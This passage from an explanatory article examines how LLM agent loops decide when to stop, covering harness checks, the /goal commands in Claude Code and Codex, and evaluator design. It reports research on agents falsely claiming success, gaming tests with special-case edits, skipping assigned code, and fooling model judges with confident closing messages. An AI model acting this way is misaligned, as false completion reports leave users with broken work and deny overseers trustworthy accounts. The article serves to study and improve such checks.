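Wang and colleagues also read the source code of five systems that ship inside finished products, including the voice framework LiveKit and the home-automation program Home Assistant. All five check for tool calls, and some have unusual rules for edge cases. In Pipecat, another voice framework, a tool that returns an empty result triggers no further model call, so a tool can end the run by accident. When LiveKit reaches its cap, it blocks further tool calls but still requests a reply, so that the agent doesn't go silent on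 the caller.

Relying on the model to decide when to stop is convenient because a developer doesn't have to write a check for every task. But Wang and colleagues tested how accurately models report their progress and concluded that frameworks shouldn't control a task based on these reports alone.

### Recording why the loop ended

A harness can stop at a sensible point but record the wrong reason. In OpenHands, a coding agent, the harness sets the status to `FINISHED` when the model replies with text and no tool call. The code defines `FINISHED` as having completed the task, and a separate detector assigns another status, `STUCK`. But a model that stops halfway to ask a question, or whose reply trails off, also gets `FINISHED`.

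Macedo recommends naming the possible endings in advance: success, no-op (there was nothing to do), blocked, stalled and exhausted. An error or an empty budget must never count as success. In the public collection that Macedo classified, 74% of the fifty loops named their endings. For the date repair, the rule might look like this:

```
def stop_reason(output, state, steps):
    if state.tests_passed == 12:        return "success"
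    if state.rounds_without_gain >= 3:  return "stalled"
    if steps >= 50:                     return "exhausted"
    if not output.tool_calls:           return "unverified"
    return None                         # call the model again
```

The order of the checks matters because if the check for tool calls came first, a closing message after a successful repair would get the label "unverified", and the user would have to look up the test results to learn that the repair had worked. A program that starts the next job automatically also needs the right label, since it should deploy the library after "success" but not after "exhausted".

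### The goal command in Claude Code

Claude Code and Codex both added a `/goal` command in 2026, which puts a loop around whole turns. When the model writes a closing message, the harness can start another turn instead of returning control to the user as usual. The two products differ in what decides whether to start another turn.

Anthropic's documentation describes the following sequence for Claude Code.

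1. The user types `/goal` and a condition of up to 4,000 characters. The condition also serves as the first instruction, and a turn begins at once.
2. When the turn ends, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to an evaluator, which by default is a small, fast model.
3. The evaluator returns a verdict and a short reason. "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the reason as guidance. "Met" clears the goal and records it as achieved. "Impossible" clears the goal and records a failure.

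The evaluator can't run commands or open files. Suppose the model edits `orders.py` and writes "The date test should pass now" without running the tests. The latest test results in the conversation show a failure, so the evaluator should return "not yet met", perhaps with the reason that no tests have run since the last edit. If the model writes "All 12 tests pass" without running them, the evaluator has to detect that no test output supports the claim. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate.

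Users who want an independent check can write a Stop hook, which is a script or prompt that Claude Code runs after every turn. A script could run the tests itself and start another turn if any failed. The goal command is a shortcut for a prompt-based Stop hook.

The documentation also suggests limiting a run with a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns". Claude reports its progress against the clause after each turn, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the run has reached the limit, so the limit depends on both models tracking the count correctly. The Claude Agent SDK, the library for building on the same loop, offers a hard limit that the program itself enforces.

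Claude Code clears the goal after some errors, such as an exhausted credit balance or an unavailable model, because only the user can fix them. If the connection drops, it retries up to three times and then pauses the goal. If a sub-agent or a command is still running in the background when a turn ends, Claude Code skips the evaluation. Once background work has held up the goal for 30 minutes, the harness lists the running tasks and prompts the model to stop or repair any that are stuck.

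### The goal command in Codex

OpenAI released its goal command at the end of April in Codex version 0.128.0. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) called it OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. Unlike the bare Ralph loop, the command continues in the same conversation and has ways to stop.

Codex stores the goal as a record that contains the objective, a status, an optional token budget and the number of tokens used. When a turn ends, the harness starts another with a hidden prompt if the goal is still active, some budget remains and no message from the user is waiting. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, an undated Chinese analysis of the source code, reproduces much of this prompt. The prompt repeats the objective, gives the remaining budget and requires an audit before the model declares the goal achieved. In this audit, which "must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious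 remaining work", the model has to derive concrete requirements from the objective and check them against the current state.

If the audit succeeds, the model calls a tool that sets the status to "complete", and no further turn starts. The model has little control over the rest of the record.

| Change of status | Who or what can make it |
|---|---|
| Complete | The model, after the audit |
| Blocked | The model, after the same obstacle in at least three goal turns in a row |
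| Paused, resumed or cleared | The user or the system |
| Budget-limited | The system, when the tokens run out |

*Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) describes the April code, in which the model could change a goal's status only by marking it complete. The "blocked" option came later. When the budget runs out, the harness prompts the model to summarise its progress and name the next useful step. OpenAI's guide to goals states that reaching the budget is not the same as completing the objective.

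### Independence or access to the evidence

Claude Code's evaluator is a model that didn't do the work, but it sees only the conversation, so it couldn't find the special-case edit for "03/04/2026" if the edit never came up there. In Codex, the model audits its own work. It can reopen files and rerun tests, so it could find the line in `dates.py`, but it may accept it as a reasonable fix because it wrote it.

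OpenAI's guide says a goal shouldn't count as complete just because the model believes it is probably done. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells users that Codex will stop "when it's confident it has reached the stopping condition". Both statements are accurate, because the prompt tells the model to look for evidence, and the loop ends when the model judges that evidence sufficient.

Macedo argues that the model doing the work and the model judging it should be separate and should not share context. When one model does both, its scores can rise while the quality of the work doesn't. Claude Code only partly follows this approach, since its evaluator is separate but relies on the working model's account. The agent Hermes has a third version, which Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes as directly inspired by Codex. Its judge checks the model's last response against the goal, and a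 turn budget limits the run. Checking so little text takes little compute, but it makes the judge less likely to notice that a test wasn't run.

### Writing a completion condition

OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that the text of a goal is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. A vague goal therefore misleads the agent about both what to do and when to stop. OpenAI's guide lists six parts of a strong goal. The table applies them to the failing-test example and adds the limit Anthropic suggests.

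| Part | Wording for the date repair |
|---|---|
| Outcome | `parse_date` reads day-first dates correctly |
| Verification | Run `pytest` after the last edit and show all 12 tests passing |
| Constraints | Don't edit, skip or delete a test; don't add code for individual dates; keep American orders working |
| Boundaries | Change only `dates.py` and `orders.py` |
| What to do between attempts | Note which tests broke and what to try next |
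| When to give up | If two tests require contradictory behaviour, stop and name them |
| Limit | Stop after 20 turns |

Only the outcome, verification and constraints together define success. If V means that the verification shows the outcome, C that all the constraints hold, B that the agent is blocked and L that it has reached the limit, then

success = V and C, while stop = (V and C) or B or L.

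A stop condition without C would accept the one-line special case, since all 12 tests would pass. If the condition left out B and L, the agent would be allowed to stop only by claiming success.

The condition can also be too narrow. OpenAI warns that an agent told to "Fix the failing checkout test" may miss the real problem if it lies in something the checkout depends on. OpenAI prefers a goal that requires the whole test suite to pass without changes to the code's public behaviour. If the goal in the date repair had mentioned only `test_day_first`, the loop would have stopped after the first edit, with American orders broken.

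The verification should use the most dependable check available. Macedo ranks five kinds of check by how well they let a loop run unattended. Deterministic checks, such as tests, come first, followed by rules that a program can apply to text, such as a required format. Delayed results from real use are third, another model's opinion is fourth, and a person's approval is last, even though a person's judgement may be the best of the five. A test can check whether `parse_date` works, but judging whether its error messages are friendly takes a model or a person, even if the condition includes the word "verified".

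People still overlook loopholes. In *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes asking Codex to draft a goal, list the loopholes a lazy future model might use to satisfy it, and then close them. Its engineers had noticed that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when asked to read everything, so they built a tool that records which lines it has read. A program can then check whether Codex has read all the code. Trail of Bits adds newly discovered shortcuts to the next version of the prompt, so its conditions get longer over time.

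### Detecting a lack of progress

A well-written stop condition ends the loop when the work succeeds, but the work may also stall. A harness that detects a stall early can avoid most of the computation that running to a hard limit would use.

Both goal commands check for turns without tool calls. Codex suppresses the next automatic turn after one such turn, while Claude Code returns control to the user after several in a row and leaves the goal set. This check catches an agent that only talks about the task, but not one that keeps rerunning the same failing test. A harness can detect that repetition by comparing each tool call and its result with earlier ones.

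Going round in circles is harder to detect. Suppose the agent never thinks of the `month_first` option. It switches the format to day first, which breaks `test_us_orders`, then back to month first, which breaks `test_day_first`, and so on. Every edit and every error message differs from the one before, but the number of passing tests stays at 11. If sₜ is the number of passing tests after edit t, the harness can stop when the last k edits have brought no new best:

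max(sₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, sₜ) ≤ max(s₀, …, sₜ₋ₖ).

With k = 2, the harness would stop this agent after its second edit. With k = 1, it would also have stopped the successful repair, because that repair's first edit left the number at 11. Macedo's example loop for raising test coverage ends after two rounds without progress, but a larger rewrite may need many edits before any test result changes. Any choice of k will stop some agents too early and let others run too long.

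### Stopping when the meaning no longer changes

Many tasks have no score like the number of passing tests. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, proposes watching the text instead. In the loop that Shrivastava studied, one model writes an answer, another criticises it and the first revises it. After each round, a program turns the draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. If eₜ is the embedding of draft t, the distance from the previous draft is

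dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁),

which is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The loop stops when the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. The full version has three further conditions, and also stops when the critic approves the draft, when a judge model's quality score stops rising, or after six rounds.

One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The distances between successive drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped at the fourth draft and saved two rounds. By then, the answer had grown from 16 words to 162.

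Shrivastava proves that the loop always ends within the maximum number of rounds. The round counter rises by one each time, and the final rule stops the loop at the maximum regardless of the other signals. Any loop with a hard limit on rounds has the same guarantee, which does not depend on the embeddings. Shrivastava withdrew a claim, made in an earlier version of the project, that the drafts were mathematically guaranteed to converge. In the tests, distances shrank on average, but they shrank at every round in only about 5% of runs.

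Shrivastava compared several stopping rules on the same drafts for 60 questions, with six rounds as the baseline.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with baseline | Change in quality score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between drafts, with the cap | 3.92 | 38% fewer | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.00 | 53% fewer | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.00 | 86% fewer | +0.030 |
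| Full version with the quality judge | 2.40 | 129% more | −0.004 |
| Best draft, chosen with hindsight | 2.73 | 170% more | +0.115 |

Stopping after three rounds saved more than the 38% that Shrivastava presents as the main practical result, at about the same quality. Keeping the first draft did best of the practical rules, although its advantage could be due to chance. The full version stopped earlier than the distance rule but used far more computation, because the judge had to score every draft. Stopping only when the critic approved a draft made no difference, because the critic never approved one before the sixth round.

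In the last row, the best draft for each question scored much higher than the one any practical rule chose, so knowing which draft to keep would help more than knowing when to stop. A loop that always returns its last draft can discard a better one from an earlier round.

These results come from short factual questions that a single draft can often answer, with a small model as writer, critic and judge. They may not hold for long reports, where later drafts add material. The method also works poorly for code. Swapping `%m` and `%d` in `dates.py` hardly changes the text, so the distance would be close to zero, but it changes how the function reads a date.

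### Earlier theories of stopping

The same ideas appeared in psychology, reinforcement learning and philosophy long before LLM agents. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed a basic unit of behaviour called TOTE (test, operate, test, exit). A person hammering a nail tests whether its head is flush with the wood, strikes it if it isn't, tests again and exits once it is. Units can contain other units. For example, each stroke can have its own test for whether the hammer is up or down.

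A harness that runs the tests after every edit and exits when all 12 pass is a TOTE (test-operate-test-exit) unit. An ordinary agent loop isn't quite one, because the model can exit without testing. A TOTE unit also exits only when its test passes, so a person following one to hammer a nail flush would keep hammering even if the nail hit a knot in the wood.

Reinforcement learning allows more ways out. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined an option as a course of action with three parts: the states in which it can start, a policy for choosing actions, and a termination function β. For each state s, β(s) is the probability that the option ends there. The probability that it ends at exactly the nth state it reaches is

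(1 − β(s₁)) × … × (1 − β(sₙ₋₁)) × β(sₙ).

In an agent loop that ends when there are no tool calls, one model serves as both the policy and the termination function. Its probability of producing a closing message instead of another action, given the history, plays the role of β. Claude Code's goal command moves part of this decision to a second model. Sutton and colleagues also noted that an option can't time out if β depends only on the current state, because the state doesn't record how long the option has been running. Similarly, a harness needs its own step counter because the contents of `dates.py` don't show how many attempts the agent has made.

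In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined a persistent goal as one that an agent believes it hasn't yet achieved and keeps until it believes either that it has achieved it or that it never can. These two beliefs correspond to the "met" and "impossible" verdicts of Claude Code's evaluator. They also described goals that depend on a reason, and an agent may drop such a goal when it no longer believes the reason holds. For instance, if the shop stopped using the date library, there would be no reason to finish the repair, and the user could clear the goal.

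A budget limit fits none of these cases, because the harness ends the work even though the goal may still be unmet, achievable and worth pursuing. Codex therefore needs a separate status for it. Cohen and Levesque's definition also depends on what the agent believes, even if the belief is false. An agent that wrongly believes all 12 tests pass may drop the goal without breaking their rule, and a harness that relies on the agent's completion signal will end the loop.

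## Is the agent right when it says the task is finished?

Most agent loops end when the model signals that the task is complete, so a wrong signal ends the work at the wrong time. Several 2026 studies compared these signals with independent records of what the agents had done, and found that some agents reported success when nothing had changed, while others kept working after they had finished the task. Adding a second model to judge the work helps less than one might expect.

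### Stopping too early and carrying on too long

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists ten ways agents fail, two of which concern the end of a task. In premature termination, the agent stops before the task is complete, and in "termination miss" it carries on afterwards. Wang and colleagues describe a real case of premature termination. An agent had to repair a phone's internet connection until it reached at least 200 megabits per second. The connection measured 27.5, but the model called its "done" tool anyway.

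Most benchmarks check only the final state, which hides both errors. Suppose five agents attempt the repair of `parse_date`.

| What the agent did | Tests passing at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the first edit and reported success | 11 | Fail |
| Stopped after the first edit and reported the failing test | 11 | Fail |
| Finished the repair, carried on and broke it again | 11 | Fail |
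| Finished the repair, then spent 30 steps rereading files | 12 | Pass |
| Finished the repair and stopped | 12 | Pass |

The first three runs get the same score but need different remedies. In the first, the user gets no warning and may release a broken library, while in the second, the user knows what is left to fix. In the third, the agent could do the job and only needed to stop. The fourth and fifth runs both pass, but the fourth costs far more.

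### False claims of success

The first run in the table is a false success, meaning that the agent says it has completed the task but the state of the environment contradicts this. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often failed runs end this way. In a typical example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either.

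Advani first used 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The eight models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Runs are scored on the final state of the environment, and 1,730 had failed. Advani sorted these failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message, counting claims of success such as "has been processed" as false successes and statements such as "I'm unable to" as honest failures. About 36% were false successes, 44% were honest failures and the rest were unclear. A human check of 200 runs confirmed 91.5% of the labels.

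False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The latter is a reasoning model, but its working tended to contain arguments that an action should have succeeded instead of checks on whether it had. The share also varied by setting, from 45% to 48% in the airline and shop tasks to only 3% in the phone company tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the phone. This may expose a false claim before the conversation ends, but Advani offers the explanation only as a hypothesis, since there was just one such setting, with 15 false successes, and it differed from the others in many ways.

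The second set of runs came from AppWorld, where coding agents work with simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. The agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a status, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation. Advani also left out runs with no status, and excluded two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" on finishing. The figure is therefore weak evidence about current agents, or about agents in general.

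False success was most common on the easiest AppWorld tasks, where agents claimed success in 88% of failures, compared with 70% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents made an average of 23 calls to the apps before falsely claiming success and 37 before admitting failure. Many of the false claims followed a long series of requests that read data but never changed it.

These percentages are shares of failed runs, but someone reading a claim of success needs to know how often such claims are false. Advani's counts for the two AppWorld designs include 2,014 claims of success, of which about 71% were false. On tau2-bench the share would be about 7%, if every successful run also ended with a claim of success. Most of this difference comes from the agents' success rates, which were 82% on tau2-bench and about a quarter among the AppWorld runs that had a status. If an agent rarely fails, its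 claims of success can be fairly reliable even if it never admits failure.

### Reports during the work

A harness may also need to track how far a task has got before it ends. Wang and colleagues tested whether models could report this at every stage of tau2-bench's phone-company tasks. They told each model to end every message to the customer with one of four tags. The tags meant that the agent needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but had more to do, or had completed the task. To find the correct tag, a program replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and read the resulting state. The state is the same whether the agent needs information or is ready to act, so the program accepted either tag before the first change.

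The results for four successive OpenAI models were as follows.

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

The figures for the last two models are from a second scoring. GPT-6 Astra wrapped all its replies in JSON, a structured data format, so the original program couldn't find a valid tag in any of them and gave the model zero. Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper and scored the replies again. A harness with an equally strict parser would have received no usable reports from GPT-6 Astra, even though its mid-task reports were the most accurate in the table.

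The very low mid-task scores come mostly from errors that would not end the loop early. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage that the task had already passed. A harness that read "ready to act" after the agent had already acted would correctly continue. The other 10% to 18% of wrong tags marked the task complete too early and could have ended the loop.

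GPT-6 Astra made the opposite error. In 70 of 135 reports after completion, it tagged the task as being at an earlier stage. A harness that waited for the "completed" tag would have kept the loop running after the work was done. Eighteen of the wrong tags came after the model had transferred the customer to a human, which was the correct ending for that task. Another 42 came before the customer had said anything to suggest that the problem was solved. The model may have treated "completed" as meaning that the customer's problem was over, and waiting for the customer to confirm this is sensible in a support conversation. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and they ran the model at its lowest reasoning effort.

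Natural conversations have few checkpoints at some stages, so Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 scenarios with fixed histories and asked the models for a report at set points. Six of the seven models reported much less reliably during the task than at its end. This time, the main problem was that they left out the tag or called a tool when they should have reported. Telling the models the correct stage barely helped, so losing track of the task was evidently not the only cause.

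These omissions cause problems if the harness depends on the reports. In live runs with eight models, the task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower with a harness that read stage tags than with one that stopped when the model made no tool calls. Missing tags ended 22.7% of the tag-based runs, and false completion tags ended 1.6%. Under the no-tool-call rule, 45.5% of runs stalled when the model wrote text when it should have acted. The models also received different instructions in the two versions, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference in completion rates.

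### Reaching a goal without reporting it

In customer service, a tool result usually shows the model whether an action worked. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models without this feedback. Each model controlled a virtual body in simulated houses, on tasks such as finding a lamp and turning it on. At each step, the model received a first-person picture but no message about whether its last action had worked. It had to end the run with a report such as "success", "fail" or "open", and a program compared this report with the hidden state of the house.

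For each run, let W be 1 if the goal holds at the end, and let B be 1 if the goal holds and the agent has also submitted a correct report. Both are 0 otherwise. The average of W − B is the share of runs in which the agent reached the goal but its report was missing or wrong. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks.

| Model | Goal reached (W) | Reached and correctly reported (B) | Difference, in points |
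|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, but their rates of correctly reported success differed by 19.7 points. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 runs, and in 201 of them it used up its steps without submitting a report. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around the house. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, correct reports came, on average, within two steps of the model reaching the goal. A model that didn't report promptly therefore usually failed to report correctly at all.

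Claude Sonnet 4's small difference is misleading because the model reached so few goals that it had little opportunity to leave one unreported. It falsely reported success in 69.9% of its runs. For each of the ten models, between 65% and 88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. Chen and colleagues point out that the model may have misjudged the scene or simply used the report to exit, and their data can't distinguish the two.

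The models then received two extra signals, one when an object was too far away and one when the path was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of reaching the goal rose by 13.9 points, and its rate of correctly reported success rose by 13.0. InternVL3.5-38B ran into fewer obstacles but gained only 1.5 points in reported success. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its correct ones rose by less than one, partly because more runs ended without a report. The feedback clearly helped models that already reported well but did little for the others.

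Coding agents normally get much more feedback than this, so the error rates probably don't carry over to them. Requiring a report may also have exposed errors that simply stopping would not. But deciding whether a lamp is on is easier than deciding whether a software project is finished.

### When every change counts as progress

A goal such as "get more people to sign up" has no obvious final state. The agent can always make another change, and each one can sound like an improvement. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) studied this with an agent that had six chances to improve a sign-up website. An evaluator accepted or rejected each change, and the harness undid the rejected ones.

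A simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated how many visitors would sign up, based on whether the site had a clear button, the size of the page, the number of sign-up steps and the length of the text. Park and Choi compared three evaluators, with three runs each. The first accepted the agent's verdict. The second was a stronger model that read all the files and the changes to them, and was told to reject anything without good evidence. The third accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

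| Evaluator | Accepted changes that didn't help | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent described all 54 of its changes to the website as improvements, but 56% of them failed to raise sign-ups. In one run that relied on the agent's own judgment, the first three changes removed steps and rewrote the landing page, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. The next three added features such as a customer's testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91. Stopping after the third change would have left a better website, but nothing in the agent's record indicated that it should stop there.

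Three runs per evaluator are too few to give precise rates, and the size of the effect depends on how Park and Choi weighted the four features. The agent would have looked better if testimonials had attracted their simulated visitors. They also report an earlier case in which an agent judged its own work on a real web service for six weeks. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while measures such as sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. This was one uncontrolled case, but it shows that the problem isn't confined to their simulator.

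### Why model judges also err

Acting as judge, Park and Choi's stronger model accepted 40% of the changes that didn't help and rejected 38% of those that did. Its reasons often matched ordinary advice on web design, but the files didn't show how the simulated visitors would respond to the changes. In a second task, the website had to meet five requirements that anyone could check by reading it, such as exactly three sign-up steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge made no mistakes on this task, but the agent still judged its own work poorly, and half of the changes it accepted achieved nothing.

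This suggests that a judge mainly needs the right evidence, but Advani found that judges did poorly even when they could see the tool results. Advani had five models judge tau2-bench runs. Most versions of the test included the tool results, and some gave the judge the full task specification with the expected actions. Judges were scored on the probability that they would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best score was 0.64, from a version without the agent's closing message. Judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion, regardless of what had happened before it.

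On AppWorld, the judges saw only lists of requests to the apps, with no closing messages to mislead them. At best, they still did little better than guessing, apparently because they took a long series of requests as a sign that the agent had completed the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse when Advani also gave it the task's instructions.

A judge can therefore fail because the evidence is missing, or because it has the evidence but relies on something else. More access to evidence helps only with the first problem. Park and Choi's five requirements were also much easier to check than a long customer-service conversation. Advani's judges, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are no longer current, and newer models may well use the evidence better. Some judges already do well on suitable tasks. Park and Choi cite EvilGenie, a 2025 benchmark in which a model judge was highly effective at detecting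 cheating in code, where it could read the offending lines directly.

Explaining a failure is harder than detecting one. In Bi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 working alone correctly identified the cause in only about 18% of cases. Their system turns the record of a run into a graph and checks for each kind of failure separately. It reached up to 54% on a set of runs in which they had planted known errors.

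Advani found that a simple statistical classifier, trained on the words in labelled runs, detected false successes better than the judges did. If staff reviewed the 10% of tau2-bench runs that it rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. But half of the runs they reviewed would be false alarms. The classifier also did much worse when Advani trained it on the airline's runs and tested it on the shop's, or vice versa, so each new use would need its own labelled examples.

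### Retrying until the evaluator accepts

Many harnesses let the agent try again when an evaluator rejects its work. This seems safe if the evaluator is usually right, but the result also depends heavily on the agent. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the evaluator accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. On any attempt, the chance of accepting a right answer is pt, and the chance of accepting a wrong one is (1 − p)f. If the attempts are independent, earlier rejections don't change these chances. The probability that the answer the loop finally accepts is right is therefore

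pt / (pt + (1 − p)f),

and the average number of attempts is 1 / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The table assumes that the evaluator accepts every right answer, so t = 1.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Accepted answers that are right, f = 0.1 | Average attempts, f = 0.1 | Accepted answers that are right, f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 1.8 | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 3.6 | 96% |
| 2% | 17% | 8.5 | 67% |

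Even with an evaluator that catches 90% of wrong answers, five out of six accepted answers from the weakest agent are wrong. That agent produces 49 wrong answers for every right one, and the evaluator accepts about five of the 49. Allowing more attempts means that more tasks end with an accepted answer, but it doesn't make those answers more accurate.

Park and Choi's judge added little. About 44% of the agent's changes were real improvements, and the judge accepted 63% of those and 40% of the others. By the formula, 56% of the changes it accepted were real improvements, a gain of 12 points over accepting every change.

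Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances limit how much this kind of retrying can help, and they measured this limit on short programming problems. Each model wrote many solutions to each problem, at least 200 on the main set. The problem's original tests decided which solutions were accepted, and a much larger set of tests determined which of those were correct. Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

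Real tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes answers accepted on later attempts less likely to be right. Suppose an agent's attempts are right 50% of the time on half of its tasks and 2% of the time on the rest, and that it accepts every right answer (t = 1) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). Of the answers it accepts on the first attempt, 78% are right. By the fifth attempt, most of the easier tasks have already ended, and only 35% of the answers it accepts are right.

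The best number of attempts is therefore limited even with unlimited computation. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, another attempt is worthwhile only if an answer accepted on that attempt would have a probability above c / (1 + c) of being right. With c = 1 the threshold is 50%, and the agent in this example should stop after three attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number was often below ten, and that it was zero for some weak models when bugs were heavily penalized. They used models from 2024 and tests written by people. Newer models would be near the top of the table on the same problems, but developers also give them harder ones.

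An agent's attempts usually aren't independent, because the evaluator's reasons for rejecting one attempt become part of the prompt for the next. Good reasons raise p, but they can also raise f if the agent learns what the evaluator accepts without learning to do the task. It might then produce an answer like the special-case edit for "03/04/2026".

### Checking the state directly

Lowering f from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the figure for the weakest agent in the table from 17% to 67%, so a developer may gain more from a better check than from more attempts. The simplest improvement is usually to have a program check the state of the environment, as a Stop hook in Claude Code can, instead of relying on the agent's account of it. For a formal mathematical proof, a proof checker reduces f to zero, so every accepted proof is right however weak the agent is.

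A state check can help even when it gives the agent little information. In one version of their experiment, Park and Choi told the agent only whether the check had accepted each change, not the number of sign-ups. The website still reached 110.0 sign-ups on average, close to the 113.0 with full information. Most of the benefit apparently came from keeping harmful changes off the website, although this comparison also had only three runs per condition.

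A check can still fail to measure what the user wants. In one run the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their e-mail addresses, and sign-ups rose by 7. The simulator counted this as an improvement. The model judge rejected the change because the extra sign-ups would be unverified, and many businesses would consider that the better decision. The count of sign-ups therefore also accepts some answers that are wrong for the owner's real goal, so its f isn't zero when measured against that goal.

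A developer can require both a state check and a model judge to accept an answer. If their errors are independent, their acceptance rates multiply. Combining a check that accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones (t = 1, f = 0.1) with Park and Choi's judge gives t = 0.63 and f = 0.04. For an agent that is right 20% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 71% to 80%, but the loop now rejects more than a third of the right answers. The gain is smaller if the judge uses the same test results as the check, because both will miss the same errors.

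## What happens when a loop has no limit, and what does a limit cost?

An agent can keep running because its evaluator rejects good work or because the model never writes a closing message. Without a hard limit, such a run can continue to add charges until someone notices. A limit prevents this, but it also cuts off some runs that would have succeeded, and in a safety test it can make a model look less capable than it is.

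### Why the model's output can't guarantee an end

A model can always produce another tool call instead of a closing message, however well developers train and prompt it. If the chance of a closing message is 5% at every step, the average run lasts 20 steps, but about one run in 170 lasts longer than 100, and no number of steps is certain to be enough.

The chance may also fall as the run goes on, since agents tend to continue the pattern in their own history. If the chance of stopping at step n were 1/(n + 1)², it would be above zero at every step, but the probability of never stopping would be

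(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2.

Half of the runs would go on forever.

In 1949, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested a way to show that a program ends: name a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops. If the quantity is a whole number that falls by at least 1 on every pass, its starting value is the largest possible number of passes. In an agent loop, the remaining budget can play this role:

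```
budget = 50
while budget > 0:
    budget = budget - 1
    output = model(history)
    ...
```

The budget works because the harness lowers it each time the loop runs and nothing the model writes can raise it. The number of failing tests wouldn't work, because it stayed at one after the first edit in the `parse_date` repair. The number of unfinished items on a to-do list wouldn't work either, because the agent can add items.

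Tool calls also need their own time limits, because a command that waits forever for a password will hang the run even if 49 steps remain. A budget that resets each turn limits only that turn, so if a goal command can keep starting new turns, the outer loop needs a budget too.

### The halting problem

No program can reliably predict whether any given program will stop, so a developer can't count on a checker to identify every run that needs a limit. This result, known as the halting problem, goes back to Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a perfect checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it stops and stopping if the prediction is that it runs forever, so the checker would be wrong either way.

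An agent that can run commands can write and run any program, and may wait for the result before finishing. Predicting whether such an agent will stop is therefore, in general, at least as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will stop. Many particular loops are still easy to analyse, and programmers often prove that a loop ends by finding a quantity that decreases on each pass and cannot decrease forever.

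A hard limit avoids the halting problem because it doesn't require predicting whether the loop will stop. It turns the loop into a different program that certainly stops. The disadvantage is that a harness with a 50-step limit can't distinguish a run that would have finished at step 51 from one that would never have finished, so it stops both.

### Unbounded loops in published code

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Xinyi Hou and colleagues define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps "without an effective termination condition". "Infinite" here means that no effective limit covers the loop, so a loop that has always ended after two passes can still qualify.

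They built a program that searches for these loops by static analysis, which means reading source code without running it. It works in five stages.

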